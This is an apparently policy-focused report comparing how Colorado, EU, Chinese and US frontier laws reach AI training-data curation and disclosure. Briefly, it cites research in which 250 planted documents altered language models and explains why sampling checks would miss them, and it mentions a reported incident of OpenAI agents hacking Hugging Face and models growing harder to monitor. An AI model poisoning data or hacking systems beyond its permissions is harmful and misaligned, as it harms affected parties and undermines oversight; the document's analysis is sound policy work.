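The replacement law has much weaker data requirements. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to describe the categories of data they used in training, "to the extent known". The state has dropped the duties to document data governance and assess impact. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, request a human review. Those rights may fix an error in one applicant's file, but they do little about bias in the training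 data.

When Colorado's legislature rewrote its AI law, it removed duties to look for bad outcomes. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the rewrite as a move from regulating technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. The privacy group EPIC criticises the loss of many of the original safety and testing requirements in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

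The liability rules may do more to influence data. If someone sues over discrimination under existing state law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's responsibility. A developer whose poor data caused most of the problem could therefore bear most of the blame. The act also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a powerful developer could use its standard terms to pass the whole cost to its customers, and would have much less reason to improve its data.

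Several provisions limit which companies further up the supply chain can be liable. A developer is liable only when the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised or contracted for. The act does not count a company as a developer if somebody else built its component into a decision-making system without its knowledge. A general chatbot falls outside the definition if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits them. So the maker of a general model can avoid most of the exposure through its terms of use, while the firm that turns the model into a hiring tool takes on the developer's duties. A curator who publishes a general web dataset probably has no duties at all. The skin-cancer company might also be exempt from the disclosure duties, which do not apply to medical devices overseen by the US Food and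 Drug Administration.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can measure its results yet. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that draft rules published in August would extend duties to "midstream developers", which may bring in more of the firms between the original developer and the deployer. Enforcement will probably be light at first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the state's law department in the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee. Until 2030, a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks a correction is possible. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce complains that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on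 the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

### What is the case for regulating uses and outputs?

Weak enforcement in New York and Colorado does not show that regulating data would work better. A government that cannot check whether employers have posted an audit on their websites would probably struggle to inspect trillions of words of training text.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that harm often depends on circumstances that neither the data nor the model contains. Whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud, for example, depends on the link, the attachment or the sender's intentions, which the model writing it does not have access to. They conclude that many defences belong outside the model, such as in email systems that detect fraudulent messages. The argument applies even more strongly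 to data, which is one step further from use. The same chemistry textbook might help a model tutor a student or advise a poisoner.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, made a related argument in 2024 while opposing a California bill on large AI models. He pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so its manufacturer cannot guarantee that every use will be safe. He concluded that it is better for governments to regulate the application. Ng has spent years urging developers to put more effort into improving their data, but someone can think good data is very important and still doubt that a regulator should specify it.

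Output rules also still apply when methods change. A 2021 law about human annotators would have missed much of today's labelling, because models do it, and a law that prescribed how people should select data might not fit the agents that now select it. A limit on how many cancers a system misses applies whatever the source of the labels. Output rules also cover the effects of everything that happens after pre-training, including the retraining and web searches that can restore knowledge a curator removed. They leave developers free to find the cheapest repair, which may have nothing to do with data.

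Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, applies this approach to personal information on public websites. The first of Castro's three principles is that governments should prevent harmful outputs instead of restricting training inputs. If a model reveals protected personal data, the authorities should treat it like any other unauthorised disclosure. Castro thinks input rules are hard to enforce and would make models worse, because developers limited to licensed news archives and academic journals would produce models that struggle with informal language and regional dialects. The second principle is to use voluntary norms, rather than rigid mandates, for telling people when they are dealing with an AI agent.

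The third principle is a safe harbour, which gives legal protection to developers who follow certain practices. To qualify, a developer might have to respect websites' machine-readable opt-outs, filter out sensitive personal information before training, and describe in general terms the data it used. Castro's proposal is gentler than a mandate because a company could ignore these data practices and give up the protection, but it still relies on somebody checking what happened before training.

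Removing the influence of a particular piece of data from a trained model is extremely difficult, which Castro takes as a reason not to regulate inputs. A supporter of data rules could conclude the opposite, since damage that is hard to undo is worth preventing. Which conclusion is right depends on the type of damage. A company can often stop a model from revealing a person's phone number by filtering its answers, and then the number's presence in the training data may matter little. But filtering does not help if the person objects to the company having copied the number at all.

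Castro also cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 40 notable AI models from US organisations in 2024 and three from Europe, and suggests that access to training data may be one cause of the gap. Investment, computing power and the location of the largest technology firms could also explain it, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a particular data rule would hinder AI development.

### Who can prevent a data defect most cheaply?

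In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose between such rules. His least-cost avoider test assigns responsibility for a harm to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. A later version, written with Jon Hirschoff, assigns responsibility to whoever is in the best position to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it, and then to act. The difference matters for data because the person who could fix a problem at the lowest cost may not know it exists.

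Suppose 200 clinics use the invented skin classifier. The company could collect enough photographs of darker skin for a one-time cost of $500,000. Or each clinic could pay a dermatologist $10,000 a year to examine the patients whom the classifier serves badly, for a total of $2 million a year. The company is the least-cost avoider because one improvement to the data helps every customer. If bargaining were free, the clinics could pool their money and pay for the photographs themselves. In practice, they would have to find one another, agree on shares, and identify a defect in data that none of them can see. Making the company liable removes the need for the clinics to do this.

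The result changes if a single clinic has a damaged camera. Cleaning or replacing the camera would cost far less than retraining the classifier to handle bad photographs, and only the clinic knows about the problem. The same reasoning applies to the eye-disease model that failed on images with specks of dust, although in that case the developer could have asked about conditions in the clinics before collecting its data.

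Independent dataset curators are a harder case. A curator might be able to fix a labelling error in an afternoon, before thousands of models are trained on it. But some of the curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed could not tell who was using their datasets, and without knowing that, a curator cannot judge which errors will cause harm. Many curators also earn nothing from publishing, so if the law made them pay for every later harm, the sensible response would be to stop, and developers would lose datasets that outsiders can inspect. It is often better to hold the model developer liable, because it can test the data for its own purposes, pay the curator for corrections, and recover the cost from customers.

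For missing consent, the least-cost avoider is almost always whoever collects the data. The person who takes a patient's photograph can fairly easily ask permission at the time. A clinic using the classifier years later cannot get that permission, because it does not know whose photographs the company used.

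## Which AI laws already regulate datasets directly?

The European Union and China both have AI laws with detailed rules about training data. Almost all of these rules bind a company only when it sells a system, uses one or offers a service to the public. The claim that most AI regulation is downstream is therefore largely right about what triggers the rules, but it understates how much they require of data. New US state laws on the most powerful models bind model developers directly, yet contain almost nothing about datasets.

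The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared how governments treat data in their AI policies, analysing 512 policy documents from 64 countries. A small group of mostly wealthier countries with already strong open-data practices were more likely to focus on data, while low- and middle-income countries generally did not focus on it. Even the countries that emphasised data often overlooked provenance, licensing and standards, and attention to open data had declined worldwide.

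These findings support the complaint that governments neglect data, but they concern what policy documents emphasise, which can differ from what the law requires. The text of the laws is better evidence of how far they reach. A national strategy that praises open data is not binding, whereas one article of an EU regulation can bind every company that sells hiring software in Europe.

### What does the EU require of data for high-risk systems?

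The EU AI Act's main rules on datasets are in Article 10, which covers high-risk systems. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses people for credit, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The rules apply to the data developers use to train a system, tune it and test the finished version. If a system involves no training, only its test data has to comply.

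The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires the provider to manage several stages of dataset curation. The provider must consider the design choices behind a dataset, where the data came from, and how people or software prepared it, including by annotation, labelling and cleaning. For personal data, the provider also needs to know why the data was originally collected.

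The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measures. In the invented skin classifier, the label "cancer" might mean that a laboratory confirmed the disease, or only that a dermatologist suspected it. A model trained on dermatologists' suspicions will learn some of their mistakes. The provider must look for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. It must also identify gaps in the data that would stop it from complying with the Act, and work out how to fill them.

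The Act also requires that, given the system's intended purpose, its datasets be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as the provider can make them. The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page leaves out the last qualification and describes the data simply as free of errors, a standard no large dataset could meet.

Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". In the skin classifier's test, 100 of the 1,000 cancers were on darker skin, and a lawyer could not tell from the article whether that is enough. The answer depends on which patients the company expects the classifier to serve and how precisely it needs to know the detection rate for each group. A provider can also meet the requirement by combining datasets, so photographs from a single Norwegian hospital may be acceptable if the company adds photographs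 from elsewhere.

The provider must show in its technical documentation that it met these requirements. Annex IV of the Act calls for datasheets covering where the data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. An inspector could therefore examine the curation itself, which an auditor calculating impact ratios in New York does not need to do.

### What brings a dataset under Article 10?

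Article 10 covers a dataset because of a system's intended purpose, and no property of the dataset is enough to bring it under the article. The Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

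Suppose two companies download the same collection of skin photographs, some of them mislabelled. One trains a classifier that flags possible cancers for clinics. The classifier is probably high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess, so Article 10 applies to the photographs. The other company trains a search tool that helps textbook publishers find illustrations, and Article 10 does not apply. The person who collected and labelled the photographs has no duty under Article 10 in either case.

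This design makes sense for representativeness, which nobody can judge without knowing whom the data should represent. The Norwegian photographs, for example, may be adequate for a product sold only in Norway. The design is harder to justify for properties that don't depend on what somebody builds later, such as whether a patient gave consent or whether a label is correct. If a rule applies only once a product exists, these properties are checked late, when the curator may have moved on and the records may be gone.

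A provider can also get around the rule by narrowing the system's stated purpose. Under Article 10, the skin-cancer company could label its classifier as suitable for lighter skin only, because the data only has to suit the people the provider intends the system to be used on. A separate article on risk management requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, so a label that clinics would obviously ignore might not protect the company. For some systems in the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, a provider can also conclude that there is no significant risk. Article 10 then no longer applies, though the provider has to document its assessment and register the system.

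The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, which reproduces the legislators' explanation, confirms that this includes work on commercial products. A regulator therefore cannot use Article 10 to intervene while a company is choosing its filters. But once the company markets the system, it has to show that the datasets behind it met the criteria. A careful company will therefore keep records from the start, though it never has to show them if it abandons the product before launch.

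Article 10 is harder to apply to systems built on general models. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Read literally, this definition includes the trillions of words used to train the language model inside a hiring tool. The tool's maker usually cannot inspect those words, and it is unclear what it would mean for a copy of the public web to be representative for the purpose of hiring. The maker has much more control over the examples it uses to adapt the model and test the result, so Article 10 is likely to affect mainly those examples.

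The Act addresses part of this gap through contracts. Whoever supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. This duty could apply to data vendors if a dataset counts as a component. But it does not apply to people who publish components other than general-purpose AI models under a free and open-source licence. A curator who gives a dataset away on those terms probably does not have to answer questions from the firms that use it.

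### Which other EU rules affect curation?

The AI Act comes closest to regulating data collection in its ban on indiscriminately collecting images of faces. One of the nine prohibited practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page is building or enlarging a facial recognition database by scraping images from websites or CCTV footage without a specific target. The ban has applied since February 2025 and can bind someone who collects these images without ever training or selling a recognition model.

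The EU AI Act's ban on scraping faces applies to selling or using an AI system that does the scraping, so a person who gathers the same faces with an ordinary program may fall outside it. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission also took the view that the ban does not cover collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of imaginary people, because the result would not be used to recognise anyone. A very large dataset of faces can therefore be lawful under this provision, though it may still breach privacy law.

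Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it intends the system to generate such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ban applies to outputs, but the legislators' explanation lists "data cleaning" as a possible safeguard, along with training the model to refuse and filtering its answers. A company can choose another safeguard, and many probably will, since adding an output filter is quicker than running training again.

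Providers of general-purpose AI models have their own duties, however people use the models. Under Article 53, they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting the opt-outs of copyright holders who do not want their work mined for data. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must use "state-of-the-art technologies" to do this. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training, on the form that Anthropic completed for Claude Opus 5.

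The copyright duty affects data collection, but mostly by companies that collect their own data. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply. Its commitments on opt-outs concern web crawlers that a developer runs or has others run on its behalf. A developer that downloads a finished dataset from an independent curator is still subject to Article 53, but the code contains much less guidance on how to check what the curator did.

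Providers must also keep technical documentation that regulators can request. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must cover where the data came from, how it was cleaned and filtered, and how the provider detects unsuitable sources and bias. No other part of the Act gives regulators such direct access to pre-training choices. Developers that publish their model's weights and other specified information under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough for the EU to classify it as a systemic risk. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary.

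### Are researchers exempt?

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It therefore does not stop a university team from training a model on poorly documented data to study what happens, though privacy and copyright law still apply.

The exemption becomes uncertain when the team publishes the model. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the legislators did not account for the common practice of releasing models and other materials on GitHub or Hugging Face along with a paper. Once a model is public, a company may put it into a product, and the model's sole purpose may no longer be research. Even a free release can meet the Act's definition of placing a model on the market if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". A student who posts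 code for a thesis is probably outside that definition, but a laboratory that publishes models with an industrial partner is less clearly so.

The Act regulates systems and models, and a dataset is neither, so a team that publishes only a dataset has little need of the research exemption.

### What did the 2026 amendment change?

Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 10. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the skin classifier. It is therefore too early to tell whether the EU's most detailed data rule for high-risk systems improves datasets, although some companies may have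 started to prepare.

A provider that puts the first unit of a system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could discourage providers from improving their training data. If retraining the skin classifier on more varied photographs counted as a significant change, the company would have to comply with all the high-risk duties, so it might prefer to keep the old version.

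The amendment may also narrow Article 10. The Commission can limit the article's requirements for particular products where another EU law, such as the one on medical devices, protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases. Legislators also removed machinery from the products that must follow Article 10 directly, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

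Another change to the AI Act already makes it easier for companies to check for bias. The maker of a hiring tool needs to know the ethnicity of the applicants in its test data to check whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently. EU privacy law generally restricts the use of such information, along with information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

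A company may use the sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. It must restrict and record access, use strong privacy protections such as replacing names with codes, and explain in its records why it had no alternative. It cannot pass the data to anyone else, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

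Those safeguards protect the people in the data, but they make repeated testing more expensive. A company that corrects a bias in one version of its hiring tool and then deletes the data on ethnicity may have to collect such data again to test the next version. The ban on sharing also prevents companies from pooling such data under this permission, even though a small company may have too few applicants from some groups to measure bias reliably.

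Article 4a does not help an independent curator either. It applies to providers and deployers, so a person who only builds datasets needs another legal basis for checking whether a collection treats ethnic groups fairly. Bias checks under the article are optional for everyone except providers of high-risk systems.

### Are the technical standards ready?

Article 10 is too general for an engineer to follow on its own. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for producing these standards and an extended deadline that August.

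The first standard was published in October 2026 and covers how providers manage quality within their organisations. The others, including those on dataset quality and bias, were still in development. Until they are published, a provider has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means, and a regulator may disagree. The delay was one of the main reasons legislators postponed the high-risk duties.

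By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not bring the same presumption.

### How has the Commission used its powers over general-purpose models?

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

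The reported use of these powers has had little to do with data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. It has also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

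These priorities are understandable, given that one incident involved OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face. They also suggest that data documentation will have to compete for the Commission's attention. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those about computing power and test results. Checking how a company filtered trillions of words would take at least as much expertise.

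### How do China's rules compare?

China already sets numerical limits for training data. Its main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. Article 7, which covers both pre-training and later training, requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and take effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

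Article 8 requires providers to write clear, workable rules for annotators, train the annotators, and check samples of their work. During an inspection, providers must also explain the source, scale and types of their training data and how they labelled it.

China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) set numerical thresholds in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003. Before collecting data from a source, a provider should assess its content and reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or harmful. The provider should check again after collection, then test samples from the whole dataset. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

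A random sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate how common a problem is. If 4% of a dataset is unacceptable, the sample will usually give a figure between about 3.4% and 4.6%, however big the dataset. But it is almost useless for finding something rare. Souly and colleagues used 250 planted documents to alter every model they tested. If an attacker hid those documents among a billion others, the chance that a sample of 4,000 included any of them would be about one in a thousand (4,000 × 250 / 1,000,000,000). The software check would cover about 25 of the 250, but it could miss those too, because it looks for forbidden subjects, which a planted document need not mention.

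The same document also sets specific rules for annotation. Providers should train and test annotators before they start, give them enough time, and have different people label and review within the same task. For labels that teach a model to be useful, the provider can check a sample of each batch. For labels that teach it to be safe, at least one reviewer should check each item. These rules are plainly meant for human workers and are a poor fit for a dataset like Olmo 3's 200,000 answer pairs, where the larger of two models automatically supplied the better answer.

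Some of the requirements, such as keeping collection records and not collecting from websites that refuse crawlers, would be familiar to a European regulator. Others serve political control. The document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The other risks include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. A high pass rate therefore shows that a dataset meets the government's criteria, but not that it is accurate or fair. A dataset could pass partly because the curator removed truthful accounts of politically sensitive events.

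National standards have since developed this approach. Three that took effect on 1 November 2025 cover the security of generative AI services, the data for pre-training and fine-tuning, and annotation. The standards are formally recommendations, but companies have a strong reason to follow them because services offered to the public that could influence opinion need a security assessment and must register with the authorities.

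Despite this detail, the Interim Measures apply only to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. An earlier regulation on synthetic media reaches somewhat further up the supply chain, requiring both synthetic media services and the organisations that give them technical support to manage their training data. But a curator who only publishes a dataset is not a provider under the Interim Measures. The Measures can affect that curator only through providers that use the dataset, which need a licence for an open dataset and a binding contract for one they buy.

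The EU and Chinese rules therefore cover different things. A skin classifier for hospitals would come under Article 10 in the EU once the rules apply, but it does not generate content for the public, so China's generative AI rules would not cover it. China's detailed rules on sampling and annotation would apply to a general chatbot for the public. In the EU, the chatbot's provider would have the duties for general-purpose models, but would usually not have to show that its data was representative.

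### What do US frontier laws require of data?

Three US states have laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Because the law regulates model development, a developer can have duties before it sells anything.

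Very little of the law concerns datasets, however. Training data appears mainly in the definition of a foundation model, which must be "trained on a broad data set". Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer has to publish facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but does not have to describe the training data. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models and respond to serious incidents. California's separate disclosure law, AB 2013, does concern datasets.

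SB 53 could still affect curation indirectly, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If the framework promised the kind of filtering that *Deep Ignorance* tested, which removes dangerous biology from pre-training data, the developer could be fined for skipping it. But the law does not require that promise, and a developer could rely on other safeguards instead. This gives cautious developers a small reason to keep their data practices out of the framework.

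The computing threshold excludes most of the developers who publish their data. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Ai2's largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and about six trillion tokens, therefore took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over 1% of California's threshold. The law can apply to Anthropic, whose data mix is proprietary, but Ai2 would have to train a far larger model to be covered.

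New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also mainly regulate safety plans, incidents and audits, and leave developers to decide what goes into their datasets. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might look at data filtering where a developer relies on it for safety.

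### Who is bound, and who is not?

The table compares these laws by the event that triggers them and the part of curation they affect.

| Law | Trigger | Person bound | Curation stage reached | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Marketing a high-risk system or putting it into service | Provider | Collection, annotation, cleaning, bias checks, documentation | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
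| EU ban on untargeted face scraping | Selling or using an AI system that does the scraping | Seller or user of that system | Collection | 2 February 2025 |
| EU ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | Marketing or using such a system | Provider or deployer | Cleaning, as one possible safeguard | 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Marketing a general-purpose AI model | Provider | Collection, through copyright opt-outs; documentation | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
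| China's Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Service provider | Collection, filtering, annotation | 15 August 2023 |
| California SB 53 | Training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developer | Only what the developer's own framework promises | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing frontier models | Large frontier developer | Only what the developer's own framework promises | 1 January 2027 |
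| Illinois SB 315 | Developing frontier models | Large frontier developer | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

A curator who publishes a dataset but no model is outside nearly all of these rules. The main exception is the EU's ban on face scraping. For example, Common Crawl could change how it crawls the web, affecting a large share of the world's language models, without triggering a duty under Article 10, Article 53 or any of the three state laws. The same is largely true of a data vendor, though its customers may need information from it to meet their own duties.

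Under the EU's rules on general-purpose models, a dataset developer's duties can depend on whether it also releases a model. If Ai2 had published only its Dolma 3 dataset, the rules would not have applied. Because it also published the Olmo 3 model, it may be required to have a copyright policy and summarise its training content, even though the dataset is the same. That depends on whether a non-profit's free release counts as commercial activity.

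Developers of ordinary systems also have few data duties. A company that trains a film recommender or a tool for sorting holiday photographs has no obligations under Article 10, even if its data is badly labelled. This is probably sensible for low-stakes products. Firms that fine-tune a general-purpose model take on the provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

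An employer that builds a hiring tool for its own staff to use can be a provider under the EU AI Act and have to comply with Article 10, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If the employer only assembled a dataset of past job applications and gave it to another company that built the tool, Article 10 would apply to that company.

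## Do training-data disclosures tell regulators what they need, and can they be checked?

Disclosure is the mildest kind of data rule, because developers can keep using the same data as long as they describe it. The EU and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. A summary can show roughly where the data came from, but it is usually too general to show whether the data represents the right people or whether the developer had permission to use it. Outsiders also struggle to check these summaries, because the tests they can run without the developer's help are the least reliable.

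### What do the EU and California require?

Providers must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before putting a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". New models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's data portal.

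The provider starts by identifying itself and the model, then lists the kinds of content in the training data and gives the data's overall size, but only as a range. For text, the options are less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion, so Dolma 3's six trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a dataset of two billion.

The longest part of the form covers sources. The provider must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for a given kind of content. For private data, a general description is often enough. If the provider crawled the web, it must name its crawlers, say when they ran, and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. Other fields cover synthetic data and data from the provider's own users. Finally, the provider describes how it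 respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

A large newspaper can probably find its own website in the list of domains, but a small blogger probably can't. Choosing domains by volume also leaves out sources that matter for other reasons. Souly and colleagues altered models by planting 250 documents in their training data, and a website that supplied so few would probably not make the list.

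Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites before making a generative AI system available to Californians. Popular AI (2026), a commentary site, explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or open models.

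The law lists 12 topics that the summary must address. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a court order that sets them out in full. The table groups the topics by subject and compares them with the EU form.

| Subject | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets and most heavily crawled domains by name; private data often in general terms | Sources or owners of the datasets |
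| Purpose | No separate field | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose |
| Size | A band for each kind of content | Number of data points, which can be a general range |
| Kinds of data | Text, images, audio, video or other, with a description | Types of data points |
| Copyright and licences | Whether the provider has licences; how it respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material; whether the developer bought or licensed it |
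| Information about people | Whether the provider used data from its users | Whether the data includes personal information or aggregate consumer information |
| Cleaning | Steps to remove illegal content | Any cleaning or other changes, and the reason for them |
| Dates | Latest collection date; crawling period | Collection period; dates of first use |
| Synthetic data | Whether the provider used it, and which models generated it | Whether the developer used it |

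Neither summary has to say who annotated the data, what they earned, or whether the data represents any particular group of people.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) traces how AB 2013 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. Critics complained that the bill had vague definitions and weak protection for trade secrets. Legislators replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the amount of data.

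It is unclear how much the law requires of downstream developers. According to Popular AI, the definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial update. A firm that adapts someone else's model might then have to describe pre-training data it has never seen. But Shen and colleagues read the final amendments as limiting the duty to the system's original developer. A dataset curator who releases no AI system has no disclosure duty, as under the EU rule.

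### What have companies published?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted summaries for California, which Shen and colleagues compared. OpenAI's short document covers its systems as a group and lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI gives 2018 as the approximate start of its data collection, Popular AI reports. Google's statement is similarly brief and covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information.

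Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the three. In it, the company tries to address all the topics in the law and gives some information about how it acquired and processed its data. But Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the summaries is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. Google's admission that its data may include copyrighted books is useful to a novelist, but its summary doesn't help the novelist find out whether a particular book is included.

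Ai2's documentation of Dolma 3 shows how much more a developer can publish. Few commercial developers publish as much, partly because doing so would let competitors repeat most of their work.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, scores large developers on how much they publish about their models. The average score was about 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The overall scores also cover subjects such as computing power and how people use the models, so they are only a rough guide to openness about data.

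The first edition of the index had ten indicators on data, including its size, its composition, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. Shen and colleagues, three of whom worked on that edition, note that it is unclear what each disclosure is supposed to achieve. For example, a company can earn a point for publishing the size of its dataset without helping anyone protect their privacy.

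### What would a regulator need to see?

Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of disclosure. The lowest is documentation, which describes the data and how the developer obtained it. The next is a membership query, in which an outsider submits a document and learns whether it is in the dataset. A developer can also share a sample of the data or give access to all of it. Almost everything in the EU and California summaries is documentation.

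Documentation is enough for some purposes, such as avoiding models trained on personal data, which requires only that developers say honestly whether they used any. But someone who wants to know whether their own medical record was in the data needs a membership query, which no current transparency law requires. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for this mismatch between a policy's aims and the disclosures it requires.

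Disclosures and checks are especially limited in showing whether training data is representative. Suppose a company trained a skin classifier on 100,000 photographs, and a regulator wants to know how many show darker skin. A summary might truthfully describe the data as 100,000 photographs from hospitals in three countries without giving that number. A membership query could confirm that one patient's photograph is in the dataset, but would reveal nothing about the rest.

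A random sample would be much more useful. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs show darker skin, the share in the whole dataset is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. The regulator could make that estimate without seeing the other 99,000 photographs. Full access would give an exact count but would intrude much more on patients' privacy.

European regulators will be able to ask for this kind of evidence under Article 74 of the AI Act, which gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, full access to the datasets behind high-risk systems when their work requires it. Those powers will matter more once the postponed high-risk duties begin. California's law gives regulators no equivalent right to see the data.

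Even an exact count would not establish whether the classifier is fair. Shen and colleagues point out that developers can weight underrepresented examples more heavily during training, so an unbalanced dataset need not produce a biased model. Bias can also occur in a model trained on balanced data. A regulator that cares only about missed cancers could learn more from the subgroup test, but the photographs would help explain a failure.

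### Who checks the answer, and does anyone act on it?

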